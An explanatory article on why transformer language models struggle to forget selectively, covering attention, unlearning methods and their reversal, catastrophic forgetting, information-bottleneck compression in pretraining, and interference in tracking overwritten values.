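# Why large language models struggle to forget selectively, and whether post-training can teach it

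## What forgetting and pruning mean in a language model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next piece of text. Developers build one mainly by next-token training: they feed the network an enormous body of writing and adjust it until it gives high probability to each piece, given the pieces before it. Any correlation that improves the prediction pays off under this training, whether or not it will be of use later. Selective forgetting means losing chosen information, or ceasing to use it, while keeping the rest. Pruning means much the same, with the stress on material that a task has made irrelevant. (Engineers also use "pruning" for deleting parts of a network to make it cheaper to run, which is a separate subject.)

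A user who corrects an address halfway through a conversation needs the model to drop the old one, and a publisher may want a novel removed from a model altogether. The question is whether a model can learn from next-token training to discard what a task makes irrelevant and, if not, whether later training can teach it to. There are reasons for doubt, because outdated values cause errors when a model recalls a current one (an effect psychologists call proactive interference), and memorised knowledge may get in the way of reasoning. But "forgetting" covers several different operations in a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, and a result about one may not apply to the others.

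### One sentence through a transformer

Take the sentence "Mia left Paris for Rome and now lives in Rome." Software first cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given everything up to "lives in", the model outputs a probability for each token in the vocabulary, and training compares that output with the token that actually follows. The cross-entropy loss at this position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on "Rome": about 0.69 if the model gave it 0.5, and about 0.11 if the model gave it 0.9. For a text of $T$ tokens, the loss is the average

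$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

This formula uses only the probability of the token that came next. "Paris" becomes less probable because the probabilities have to sum to one, and nothing marks it as out of date.

Training lowers the loss by making small changes to the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that define the network. The weights stay fixed once training stops, so they hold whatever the model keeps from its training text. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example in which the direct path from a token to the output scores, skipping every layer, helps to store pairings such as "Obama" after "Barack".

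Activations are the numbers that the network computes afresh for each input. The most important ones here form the residual stream, a running vector at each token position. It starts as a learned vector for the token itself, and each layer adds back a result computed from it. At the end, a final matrix turns the vector at "in" into a score for every vocabulary token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Because layers add to the stream, information in it doesn't decay automatically. Elhage and colleagues point out that it persists unless a later layer actively deletes it, for instance by adding its negative. They saw hints of such deletion in some components, whose weights looked suited to it.

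Attention moves information between positions. An attention head, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes it, gathers information from the residual streams at the current and earlier positions and adds it to the current one. At position $i$ the head computes a query vector $q_i$, compares it with a key vector $k_j$ at every position up to $i$, and mixes information from those positions in the proportions

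$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i^\top k_j)}{\sum_{l \le i}\exp(q_i^\top k_l)}.$$

Suppose that at "in" a head scores the earlier "Rome" at 4 and "Paris" at 2. "Rome" then gets $e^2$, or about seven, times the weight of "Paris". "Paris" still gets some weight because an exponential is never zero, so this kind of attention can make a token's contribution tiny but cannot remove it. At the next position, the head scores "Paris" again. So in a standard transformer the whole context (the text the model can read while it produces an answer) stays available, and forgetting part of it can only mean not using that part.

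In *Forgetting Transformer*, Lin, He and colleagues (2025) treat the transformer's lack of an explicit, data-dependent way to forget as a gap in its design. Recurrent networks, which compress text token by token into a fixed-size memory, commonly have a learned forget gate. To add one to the transformer, they give each token a gate value $f_t$ between 0 and 1 and multiply $\exp(q_i^\top k_j)$ by every gate after position $j$, up to and including position $i$. At 760 million parameters, the gated model predicted long texts better than a standard transformer and still found single planted facts in long documents almost perfectly.

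The gate is poorly suited to selective forgetting, though, because it acts on everything earlier. If the gate at the first "Rome" is 0.01, the terms for "Paris" and "Mia" both shrink a hundredfold. (Each head has its own gates, so another head may keep "Mia".) *A Self-Pruning Transformer* (2026) describes the same limitation: a system can safely delete tokens that have faded far enough, but because they fade together, the result resembles a sliding window over recent text.

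Some current models also depart from the standard design. In Qwen3.5, as Raschka describes in *hybrid attention*, three of every four layers replace ordinary attention with a recurrent module that compresses the past into a fixed-size state, and in Nemotron 3 Nano only 6 of the 52 layers are attention layers. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* adds Kimi Linear and IBM's Granite 4 as examples. The recurrent layers have to lose detail, but the remaining attention layers still store the earlier tokens, so these models can still attend to "Paris" too.

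### Three senses of forgetting

A language model can forget in three ways, and in practice one can happen without the others. It can ignore text that is still in its context, so that the word "Paris" there has no effect on the answer. It can drop information from its internal activations, so that the later layers no longer encode "Paris". It can also lose knowledge from its weights, so that a fact it learned in training no longer appears when a user asks for it.

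A model that ignores a word may still encode it. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) that, for essentially all settings of the weights, two different prompts give a transformer different vectors at the last token. Changing "Paris" to "Berlin" in Mia's sentence therefore changes the final vector, even if the model outputs "Rome" with nearly the same confidence both times. Billions of comparisons across six models found no two prompts that produced the same vector. The team also wrote an algorithm that rebuilds the exact prompt from one layer's activations by trying candidate tokens at each position until the computed vector matches the observed one. This result is weaker evidence about memory than it may sound, because it counts even differences far down the decimal places, and the proof does not cover models whose numbers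 have been rounded to fewer bits. Still, it means that "dropped from the activations" can only mean dropped as far as a particular method of reading them can detect.

Removing information from a model's activations can leave its weights unchanged. *LEACE* (2023) introduces concept scrubbing, which erases everything that a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) could use to recover a concept such as part of speech. The procedure edits the activations one layer at a time, fitting each edit after applying the edits to earlier layers. Turning the edits off restores the part-of-speech information because the weights that compute it never changed.

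Unlearning changes a trained model's weights, aiming to make it behave as if it had never seen a chosen forget set of examples, while its behaviour on a retain set stays the same. A model that stops giving the correct answer may still hold the information. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, asked models that had undergone unlearning in which year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. After a common method called negative preference optimisation (NPO), the model answered 2004. But a small decoder that the researchers trained on the model's activations at layer 28, three layers before the end, produced the correct answer, 2005.

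They explain algebraically how this can happen. If moving the final vector in some direction adds the same amount to every output score, softmax cancels the change, so the vector can hold information along that direction without affecting the output. Training can therefore keep a fact out of the output by adjusting only the last step. The researchers trained the decoder on 80% of the forget questions and scored it on the other 20%, which is evidence that it didn't just learn the answers itself. For the news questions, that leaves a small sample of about twenty, though they found the same gap on two other benchmarks.

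Removing a fact from a model's weights is also different from making the model ignore that fact in context. In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025) asked models about invented author biographies, with and without the relevant text in the prompt. Ideally, a model that has unlearned the biographies answers correctly only when given the text. Existing methods often made it fail in both cases. One method, RMU, which shifts activations on the forget set, scored below 0.05 out of 1 even when the prompt contained the answer. When the team added a training term that rewarded correct use of supplied text, average scores with the text rose to 0.98 on one model and 0.97 on another, while recall without the text stayed within about three percentage points of its level after ordinary unlearning.

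RMU failed to forget selectively there, and *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) gives a reason to expect such failures. In a small network that represents many features in a vector with fewer dimensions, features share directions, and a linear edit that removed attribute B's direction also removed attribute A's.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Neural network researchers have long used "forgetting" to describe an unwanted effect, catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills or knowledge while training on something new. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a tiny transformer that learned addition, digit reversal, digit sorting and modular addition, in that order. Accuracy on each old task collapsed as the model learned the next one. Mixing in examples that the model itself had generated for the earlier tasks eliminated the forgetting.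 In other experiments, though, small models that were already close to full capacity still had to give up old material to absorb new.

Ordinary post-training does less damage than such demonstrations might suggest. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared nearly 30 models with their earlier versions and counted the questions that each got right before a training stage and wrong after it. After correcting for lucky guesses, they found mostly low to moderate losses, with the worst on questions about culture and general knowledge.

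Selective forgetting differs from accidental forgetting in that someone chooses what to remove. Both are hard to measure, because a model that stops giving an answer may still hold the information. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on two sets of invented biographies, then on new ones whose answers overlapped with only one of the old sets. Recall of the other set collapsed, partly recovered while that set was still absent from the training data, and then slowly declined. Early training on the new biographies had shifted all the old representations in a common direction, towards the new answers, and subtracting this shift eliminated the collapse.

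Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, found a similar gap in a small transformer trained on English and French, then on English alone. It stopped producing French in fewer than 100 steps, but reintroducing French text at that stage restored the ability at once. The internal representations of French decayed only with longer training, after which relearning was much harder.

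A companion experiment with an artificial grammar varied the size of the training steps, $\eta$. The time to suppress an output scaled as $1/\eta$, as expected if every step pushes in the same direction. The time to lose the underlying representation scaled as $1/\eta^2$, as expected for a random walk, in which $t$ steps cover a distance of only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The representation was worn away by noise rather than targeted by the training, which makes this a poor way to forget selectively.

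### Post-training, and how far a result carries

Pretraining is the first, large round of next-token training, and post-training is everything that developers do to the weights afterwards. It comes in a few main kinds:

- Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and goes by the name of instruction tuning when those examples pair requests with good responses.
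- Preference training takes pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one.
- Reinforcement learning has the model produce its own answers, scores them, and makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less so.
- Unlearning changes the weights to undo the effect of a forget set.

Fine-tuning gives the model an output to imitate. The other kinds of post-training can give it a subtraction signal, which lowers the probability of an output or rewards removing content. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since Luo and colleagues' English-only training suppressed French without penalizing it. Prompting a model to act as if it did not know something is not post-training, because it does not change the weights.

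A claim to have taught a model to forget, by any method, can hold at three levels. If a developer trains a model on sentences like Mia's until it reliably gives the latest city, the weakest claim is that it also does so for people and cities that were not in the training data. A stronger claim is that the habit carries over to new tasks, such as using the corrected figure in a set of accounts or the last value of a variable in a program. The third is resistance to recovery, meaning that the supposedly forgotten material does not come back under rephrased questions, a probe of the activations, or a little more training. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a comparable checklist for unlearning, covering thoroughness (including under attack), retained usefulness, scalability and persistence.

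Impressive unlearning results often shrink after further training. In tests by Reisizadeh and colleagues, NPO cut a model's score for word-for-word recall of news articles from 56.3 to 0.3, but brief fine-tuning on a small part of the forget set brought it back to 41.5. With RMU on the invented biographies, a score for correct answers fell from 26.7 to 17.4 and then returned to 26.4. This return of supposedly removed knowledge is called relearning. Some of the rebound is new learning, because the test covers the whole forget set, including the part used for fine-tuning. However, *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) reports that erased knowledge resurfaced even when the further training used other data, because the network tended to drift back to its original encoding. It is still unknown whether this also happens in the larger models in practical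 use.

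## What next-token training keeps and discards

Next-token training rewards any correlation that improves prediction and does not penalize keeping information. A small example is enough to calculate how much a weak cue improves a model's predictions, and how much it worsens them if the correlation later fails.

### Why the loss rewards weak cues

Suppose half of all film reviews end with "good" and half with "bad", and call this last word $Y$. The reviewer's description of the film, $C$, points to the right word in 90% of reviews, and the studio's name, $S$, does so in 80%. Suppose also that, given $Y$, the two cues err independently.

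An ideal predictor combines the cues by multiplying their odds. The description gives odds of 9 to 1 for its word, and the studio gives odds of 4 to 1 for its word. When the cues agree, which happens in 74% of reviews, the combined odds are 36 to 1, a probability of 0.973. When they disagree, the description's word is still more likely, but only by 9 to 4, a probability of 0.692. The average loss is 0.469 bits for a predictor that uses only the description and 0.364 bits for one that uses both cues.

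In general, the cost of ignoring $S$ when $C$ is known is

$$I(Y;S \mid C) = H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid C, S).$$

Here $H(Y \mid C)$, the conditional entropy, is the lowest average loss a predictor can reach from $C$ alone. The difference is the conditional mutual information, the number of bits $S$ adds about $Y$ once $C$ is known. It is never negative. In the example it is 0.105 bits, so an ideal predictor will use the studio's name.

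Now suppose that the predictor meets reviews from a new website, where the studio's name has become random with respect to the verdict.

| Average loss in bits | Studio name informative | Studio name random |
|---|---|---|
| Description alone | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| Both cues | 0.364 | 0.602 |

The cue that lowered the loss by 0.105 bits in training now raises it by 0.133 bits. The largest part of this increase comes from reviews in which the description is right but the studio contradicts it. These now make up 45% of reviews, up from 18%, and in each of them the predictor gives the true word a probability of only 0.692, compared with 0.9 if it used the description alone.

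The predictor's best guess, however, is the same with or without the studio's name, because odds of 4 to 1 can't outweigh odds of 9 to 1. Its accuracy stays at 90% throughout, and only its confidence becomes less reliable. Adding a second cue as strong as the studio's name changes this, because the two together give odds of 16 to 1. Using all three cues raises accuracy in training from 90% to 92.8%. If both weak cues then become random, they jointly outweigh the description a quarter of the time, and accuracy drops to 70%. A language model has many weak cues available, so the case with two weak cues is probably closer to practice.

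Adding counterexamples to the training data only partly helps. If half of the training reviews came from the new website, and nothing in the text marked which ones, the studio would still predict the right word 65% of the time. The ideal predictor would give the studio less weight, but not zero. The weight would reach zero only if the correlation vanished from the training data, or at least vanished once $C$ is known.

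Real networks can do worse than an ideal predictor. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* describes networks that learn a simple explanation for most of the data and memorise the exceptions. In the review example, such a network could predict from the studio's name and memorise the 20% of training reviews where that prediction is wrong. The training loss would then be zero, so training would not push the network to learn from the description. The paper's proposed remedy detects memorisation from predictions on held-out examples, because memorising an exception improves the prediction only for that example.

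Next-token training can also favour forgetting. If text nearly always continues with a person's newest city, the earlier city, "Paris", adds little to the prediction once "Rome" is known, and a model that lets "Paris" interfere has a higher loss. Small transformers can learn to suppress this kind of interference. But training doesn't push a model to ignore a cue that consistently improves prediction across the training data. This may be partly why language models show semantic leakage, where an irrelevant word in the prompt influences the answer.

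### The information bottleneck

The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed in 2000, does put a price on keeping information. Let $X$ be the input, $Z$ a representation computed from it, and $Y$ the thing to predict. The best representation is the one that minimises

$$I(X;Z) - \beta\, I(Z;Y).$$

The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ is the number of bits the representation $Z$ carries about the input $X$, and $I(Z;Y)$ is the number it carries about the target $Y$. The number $\beta$ sets how much weight $I(Z;Y)$ gets relative to $I(X;Z)$. At $\beta = 0$, the best representation maps every input to the same point. As $\beta$ grows without limit, the $I(X;Z)$ term becomes negligible and the best representation is the one that best predicts the target.

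In the review example, the input is the pair of cues. A representation that keeps only the description holds 1 bit about the input and 0.531 bits about the last word. One that keeps both cues holds 1.827 bits about the input and 0.636 bits about the last word. Keeping the studio's name therefore adds 0.827 bits about the input and 0.105 bits about the last word. If these are the only two options, the name is worth keeping only if $\beta$ is above about 7.9.

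So a bottleneck can discard a cue that pure prediction would keep. But it ranks cues by how much they improve prediction per bit, regardless of whether they will still hold later. If the description were the cue that stopped working on the new website, the same objective would still discard the studio's name and keep the description.

Ordinary training has no explicit compression term, but in 2015 Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky proposed that deep networks learn to compress their input anyway. The layers first gain information about the target, then lose information about the input that isn't needed to predict it. They expected the second phase to produce representations that work well on new data. If this also happens in language models, pretraining includes a kind of forgetting without an explicit objective for it.

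### Two phases in pretraining

*Learning Is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of this idea on language models. It calls $I(X;Z)$ complexity and $I(Y;Z)$ expressivity, and defines a representation's optimality as expressivity divided by complexity.

These quantities are hard to measure in a large model because the usual method, which sorts each number in the long activation vectors into bins, needs too much memory. Conklin and colleagues approximate them with a method called soft entropy. They scale every activation vector to length one and pick 100 random reference points on the unit sphere. Each vector gets 100 weights that sum to one, with more weight on reference points in nearby directions. The weights come from a softmax over cosine similarities, whose temperature they adjust for the number of entries in each vector. Averaging the weights over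 all tokens gives a distribution for each layer, and its entropy measures how widely the vectors spread.

To measure how much information the vectors contain about the current token, they repeat the calculation for each token separately. If the vectors at "Rome" cluster much more tightly than vectors in general, and other tokens show the same pattern, you can tell a lot about which token a vector belongs to from its direction. The mutual information is the overall entropy minus the average entropy within each token, weighted by token frequency. They run this on 10,000 samples of web text, with up to 512 tokens of context.

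OLMo2 is an open family of models whose developers released copies saved at many points in pretraining. In the 7-billion-parameter version, complexity and expressivity both rose at first. Then, roughly when the prediction loss began to level off, complexity fell while expressivity held steady. Tishby and Zaslavsky had predicted this order, and the second phase took up most of pretraining. The pattern also appeared on two other datasets, and with 50 reference points instead of 100.

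The 32-billion-parameter model behaved similarly, but the 1-billion-parameter model did not. It went through the first phase normally, then oscillated and moved slowly away from optimal compression. A small model may lack the capacity to find a compact code for so much text, and results from other model families support this explanation. SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters and 11 trillion tokens of training, also failed to compress well. But the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, trained on only about 300 billion tokens, did follow the two phases, while the 6.9-billion-parameter version was still expanding after training on the same amount of text. The amount of text relative to the model's size therefore seems to matter more than size alone.

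Conklin and colleagues then compared the expressivity, complexity and optimality of 47 finished models from six families with the models' average scores on six benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following. Expressivity alone did not predict the scores ($r = 0.08$). Models with lower complexity tended to score higher ($r = -0.38$), and optimality predicted scores more strongly ($r = 0.52$). Scores also tended to be higher when less of a model's information was about the current token alone and more was about the few tokens before it.

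The strongest predictor was preference information, meaning how well a model's activations separate responses that raters preferred from those they rejected ($r = 0.76$). Conklin and colleagues point out that the raters often preferred the more correct answer, so part of this correlation may just mean that models which can tell right answers from wrong ones do better on tests.

These are correlations across models that differ in many ways at once. A developer with better data may well get both higher scores and tighter compression without one causing the other. The 47 models are also not fully independent, because models from one family share data and training recipes.

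### What counts as irrelevant

"Irrelevant" has a narrow meaning in these results. The target $Y$ is the text that follows, and the input $X$ is the text up to the current token. Ideally both would cover the whole context, but most long sequences occur only once, so there would be nothing to average over. Conklin and colleagues therefore look at no more than four tokens on either side, and most of the comparison across models uses a single token. On this measure, the model discards information that doesn't help to predict the next few tokens of ordinary web text. The studio's name would count as relevant, and so would "Paris" in the sentence about Mia if people who have moved tend to mention their old city again.

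The measure of optimality has its own problems. Computing the true limit on compression was feasible only for vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens, so Conklin and colleagues use a simpler bound, the line on which every bit of complexity yields one bit of expressivity. They note that this is generally looser than the true limit. In the review example, no representation that carries any information can reach the line, because even a perfect record of both cues leaves the last word uncertain. And dropping the studio's name raises optimality there from 0.35 to 0.53, although the predictions get worse. A high score for optimality can thus mean that a model has thrown away something useful. (Some of the four-token estimates even land on the wrong side of the bound, which Conklin and colleagues put down to sparse data.)

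A more basic difficulty is defining what it means for a network to lose information about its input. If the exact vector identifies the prompt, as Nikolaou and colleagues' proof implies, the true $I(X;Z)$ can't fall during training.

Information theorists had found the same problem in older networks. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, showed that in standard networks with smooth activation functions the true mutual information is constant if the inputs are discrete and infinite if they are continuous. The apparent compression in earlier experiments therefore had to come from the estimation method, which sorted activations into bins. To find out what the binned estimate was measuring, they added a little random noise inside the network, which makes mutual information well defined, and watched how mutual information changed.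 It fell as the vectors for inputs of the same class moved closer together and the noise made them harder to tell apart. The binned estimate tracked the same clustering.

Soft entropy is a smoothed version of binning, so the compression phase in OLMo2 presumably has a similar interpretation. The vectors for different tokens came to overlap more in direction, at the resolution of 100 reference points. The estimate ignores the vectors' lengths. Clustering could still affect behaviour a great deal, since later layers are likely to process nearby vectors similarly. But a token's identity may remain in the fine detail, where a more sensitive method could recover it, and this is a much weaker kind of forgetting than "discard" suggests.

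### Whether compression explains generalisation

Researchers began disputing the second half of the theory, that compression is why networks generalise, soon after its first experimental support appeared in 2017. In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) repeated the original experiment on a small network with the activation function tanh and found the two phases again. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, which is far more common in practice, the compression phase disappeared.

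A network with a single hidden unit is enough to explain why. The tanh function maps every number to between $-1$ and $1$. As training increases the unit's weight, nearly all inputs produce outputs close to $-1$ or $1$, which fall into the two outermost bins. The estimate then drops to about one bit, the information in a coin flip. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the positive outputs keep spreading out as the weight grows, and the estimate keeps rising. Saxe and colleagues also found that some networks generalised without compressing and others compressed without generalising.

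Goldfeld and colleagues report a similar case. One of their networks reached 97% accuracy on new data, but its loss on that data started to rise late in training while two of its layers were still compressing. When they constrained the weights so that tight clusters couldn't form, the network barely compressed, its accuracy was 98%, and its loss did not rise.

Later findings are mixed and do not restore the original claim. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) lists several studies that did find compression in ReLU networks using other estimators, and it notes that the result depends strongly on bin size. The review *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) concludes that the relation between compression and generalisation is not simple.

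More recent evidence comes from grokking, in which a small network memorises its training examples quickly but starts to solve new ones only much later, and rather suddenly. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) followed 29 training runs of a small transformer. All of them fitted their training data within 250 steps but began to generalise anywhere between step 6,500 and step 21,000. The number of directions that the representations used dropped most steeply almost exactly when each run began to generalise (a correlation of 0.99). Simpler networks trained on random labels, which can only be memorised, hardly compressed at all. The number of directions they used fell by 1.1%, against 10.5% in networks of the same type that did generalise. So compression accompanies generalisation closely here, and memorisation alone doesn't produce it. The timing is equally consistent with the network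 finding a general rule first and needing fewer directions as a result.

Saxe and colleagues gave a network some inputs that mattered for the task and others that did not. The network's information about the irrelevant inputs fell during training, even though its total information about the input could keep rising. This happened while the network learned the task, with no separate compression phase. The result is good evidence that ordinary training can discard information selectively, but it concerns the easy case, where $I(Y;S \mid C)$ is zero and keeping the cue does not reduce the loss. The studio's name is a harder case because it does reduce the loss on the training data.

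### What post-training changes

If pretraining keeps whatever helps to predict text, post-training might change what the model keeps by changing what it has to predict. Conklin takes this view in *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, an essay that accompanies the research paper. MP3 files leave out sounds people can't hear, and JPEG files leave out colour variations people hardly notice. Similarly, next-token training leaves out what doesn't help predict the next token. Preference training replaces the target $Y$ with responses people like, so, according to the essay, "information relevant only to raw text continuation gets pushed out".

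The measurements support only part of this. Conklin and colleagues compared Llama and Gemma models before and after post-training. Llama models and Gemma 3, the newest Gemma release in the comparison, consistently had more preference information after post-training. Earlier Gemma models showed no clear pattern. Complexity barely changed in either family. The researchers conclude that pretraining does the broad compression and post-training edits what the model contains.

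"Edits" may be too strong a word, since the only change they measured in one direction is an addition. Complexity is information about tokens, and preference information is about which of two responses raters liked. The two don't compete for a fixed total, so a rise in one doesn't imply a loss of anything else. If post-training had removed a lot of information about the input, complexity would probably have fallen, but it hardly changed. Post-training could still have removed some kinds of information and added others, which an overall figure would not show.

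Results on individual benchmarks suggest that the two stages contribute different things. Optimality on web text predicted scores on mathematics, reasoning and knowledge, but had almost no relation to how well models followed precise instructions, such as keeping to a word count ($r = 0.07$). Preference information did predict this ($r = 0.39$). Dropping distracting material at a user's request is arguably closer to following instructions than to knowing facts. If so, better compression in pretraining may do little to improve it.

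### How human categories differ

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) asked whether models compress concepts the way people do. They used ratings that psychologists collected in the 1970s for 1,049 items in 34 categories. The ratings record which items belong to a category and how typical they are of it. For example, most people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin.

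The researchers took vectors for these words from more than 40 models and grouped them by distance. The groups matched the human categories fairly well, with an agreement of about 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The vectors matched human ratings of typicality much less closely. In most next-token models, the similarity between the vectors for an item and its category correlated with those ratings at below 0.15. BERT, an older and much smaller model that learned by filling in missing words, reached 0.38 on one of the datasets.

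They also scored each way of grouping the items by

$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;G) + \beta D,$$

where $I(X;G)$ is how many bits the group $G$ reveals about which item $X$ it is, and $D$ is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its group. Putting everything into one group makes the first term zero and the second large. Giving every item its own group does the reverse. Groups from every model had lower scores, and so a better trade-off by this measure, than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep distinctions that look inefficient but help them to think flexibly.

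This comparison favours the models because k-means, the method that sorted the vectors, minimises the same squared distances that $D$ measures, whereas people formed their categories for other purposes. The low correlations with typicality are stronger evidence, but a model might still store how typical a penguin is in a form that the similarity between two vectors doesn't capture. Shani and colleagues describe their measures as "one lens among many".

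They also found no significant relation between $\mathcal{L}$ and scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge ($r = -0.20$, $p = 0.51$). This is probably not a serious conflict with Conklin's correlation of 0.52, because this comparison included only 13 models, so even a true correlation of that size could easily have gone undetected. The two teams also define compression differently. A representation scores better on Conklin's measure if it predicts the following text, whereas $\mathcal{L}$ depends only on how tightly the items cluster, so it can't distinguish discarding noise from discarding something useful.

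The two studies do agree about the course of training. In the first version of OLMo, also with 7 billion parameters, Shani and colleagues found that categories formed quickly and that a long, slower reorganisation followed. During the reorganisation, the layer whose groups best matched the human categories moved from near the end of the network towards the middle.

### Adding compression to pretraining

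If compression does help, pretraining could optimize for it directly. *Memorization-Compression Cycles Improve Generalization* (Yu, 2025) proposes an objective called Information Bottleneck Language Modeling (IBLM), which minimizes the total entropy of a model's layers while requiring the model to predict as well as possible.

To make this something a computer can optimise, Yu uses a substitute called matrix-based entropy. Take the vectors for all the tokens in a sequence, form the matrix of their inner products, and let $\lambda_i$ be its eigenvalues, which measure how much the vectors vary along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The entropy is then

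$$S_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log\sum_i \left(\frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

This is zero if all the vectors lie along one direction and $\log k$ if they spread evenly over $k$ directions. Lowering it therefore pushes the model to use fewer directions.

Adding this entropy to the loss often failed. The entropy fell almost to zero, and predictions got worse because the representations had lost their structure. But when Yu trained a model on prediction alone, the entropy still fell gradually. During training, the weight changes that would improve prediction alternated in irregular cycles between lowering the entropy and raising it.

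This suggested Gated Phase Transition (GAPT), an algorithm that deliberately switches the entropy penalty on and off. It first trains on prediction alone, then adds the penalty when the loss has stopped improving for a set number of steps. It removes the penalty when the entropy stops falling, or sooner if the loss rises too far above its recent best.

Yu tested GAPT on a 12-layer model with 0.73 billion tokens of web text. The loss on new text fell from 3.31 to 3.15, so the model gave the correct token about 17% more probability on geometric average. Entropy fell by an average of 70.5% across the eight layers that had the penalty, although Yu's abstract gives 50%. This is encouraging, since one might expect a penalty on representations to make predictions worse. But the training set was several thousand times smaller than OLMo2's, and in OLMo2 the amount of text relative to the model's size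 seemed to decide whether compression worked.

In a second experiment, the model was trained to multiply numbers of one to three digits and then tested on numbers of four to six digits. On problems of the familiar length, the loss was about 0.01 with either method. On the longer problems, GAPT cut the loss by 35%, from 4.33 to 2.82. Guessing at random among the ten digits would give a loss of about 2.3 (assuming natural logarithms), so the better model was still worse than guessing and had not learned to multiply longer numbers. Training on this task was also unstable, and Yu used a separate set of long problems to decide when to stop.

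In the experiment most relevant to forgetting, a tiny network learned two tasks that pull its weights in opposite directions. Learning one task and then the other ruined performance on the first, whose error rose from 0.02 to 0.43 in one of the two orders. Training on a mixture of the tasks solved this, with an error of 0.03 on both. Training on the mixture with GAPT gave the same errors but kept the two tasks' representations about twice as far apart, relative to their spread. Greater separation might make it easier to remove one task later without harming the other, though Yu did not test this.

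Yu also presents a theorem that the gap between a network's performance on training data and on new data shrinks as the entropy of its representations falls. The theorem uses ordinary entropy, which depends on how many different vectors occur and how often. If every prompt has its own vector, the prompts alone determine this entropy, and training can't lower it. GAPT reduces the number of directions the representations use, which the theorem doesn't cover, so the support for GAPT comes from the experiments.

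None of the experiments included a cue like the studio's name, which helps throughout training and then stops working. The entropy penalty applies to every direction, and the model keeps those that reduce the prediction loss enough to offset it. Under a strong enough penalty, a model might well drop the studio's name, but it would do so because the name is a weak cue. It would keep a spurious cue that predicted better than the description.

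## Recalling the latest value after many updates

Overwritten values are a convenient test of selective forgetting because it is clear from the text which information is out of date. If a patient's chart gives a blood pressure of 120, then 128, then 125, a model asked for the current value should ignore the first two. If the earlier readings cause errors, this is called proactive interference. In retroactive interference, newer items make an older one harder to recall.

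Wang and Sun, in *Unable to Forget* (2025), adapted a standard psychological experiment on proactive interference for language models. The prompt names a set of keys, which are categories such as "visual art" or "tools", and tells the model that it will have to give the current value of each. A stream of updates follows, and then the question. Here is a short stream in the same format, with three keys and three values for each:

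> city: Paris; tool: saw; metal: zinc; tool: ruler; city: Rome; metal: iron; city: Oslo; metal: tin; tool: drill

The correct answers are Oslo, drill and tin. The main experiment has 46 keys with between 3 and 400 values each. The pairs appear in random order, except that the same key never appears twice in a row. Accuracy is the share of keys for which the model returns the last value. At 400 updates per key, the stream contains 18,400 pairs, and all but 46 of them are out of date.

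### How accuracy falls

Wang and Sun tested about 35 models, the last of them in May 2025. Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of updates $N$:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a - b \log N.$$

Each doubling of $N$ therefore lowers accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. On a web page that demonstrates the test, Wang and Sun give the example of GPT-4.1, which scored 100% at 2 updates, 82% at 12 and 25% at 400. Its accuracy fell by about 7 points per doubling between 2 and 12 updates and about 11 between 12 and 400, so the line is only approximately straight. Larger models generally declined more slowly. Of the models with 50 to 150 billion parameters, all but one had dropped to 0% by 400 updates.

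The order of the updates affected how accuracy declined. When the updates were grouped by key, accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to a certain number of updates, which varied by model, and then collapsed.

Most wrong answers were overwritten values of the right key. With few updates, models tended to return a value from just before the last one. As updates accumulated, the errors spread to earlier values, and with the most updates, many came from the beginning of the stream. Values that had never appeared among the key's updates also became more common.

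Two later studies confirm that most wrong answers are overwritten values, but they found hardly any invented ones. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) classified 9,753 errors on a very similar test. The model returned an earlier value of the right key in 56% of them, no value in 42.5%, and something that appeared nowhere in the stream in only 0.2%. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examined 333 errors by Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on a simpler task with one overwritten variable. Of these errors, 331 were old values of that variable, and none was invented.

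### Interference and length

A stream with more updates is also longer, and long texts are hard for models anyway. To separate the two effects, Wang and Sun fixed the stream at 46 keys with 125 or 350 updates each and varied only how many keys the model had to track. Llama 4 Maverick was nearly 100% accurate when tracking two keys and below 5% when tracking all 46. The results were almost the same when the stream left out the untracked keys, so the extra text made little difference.

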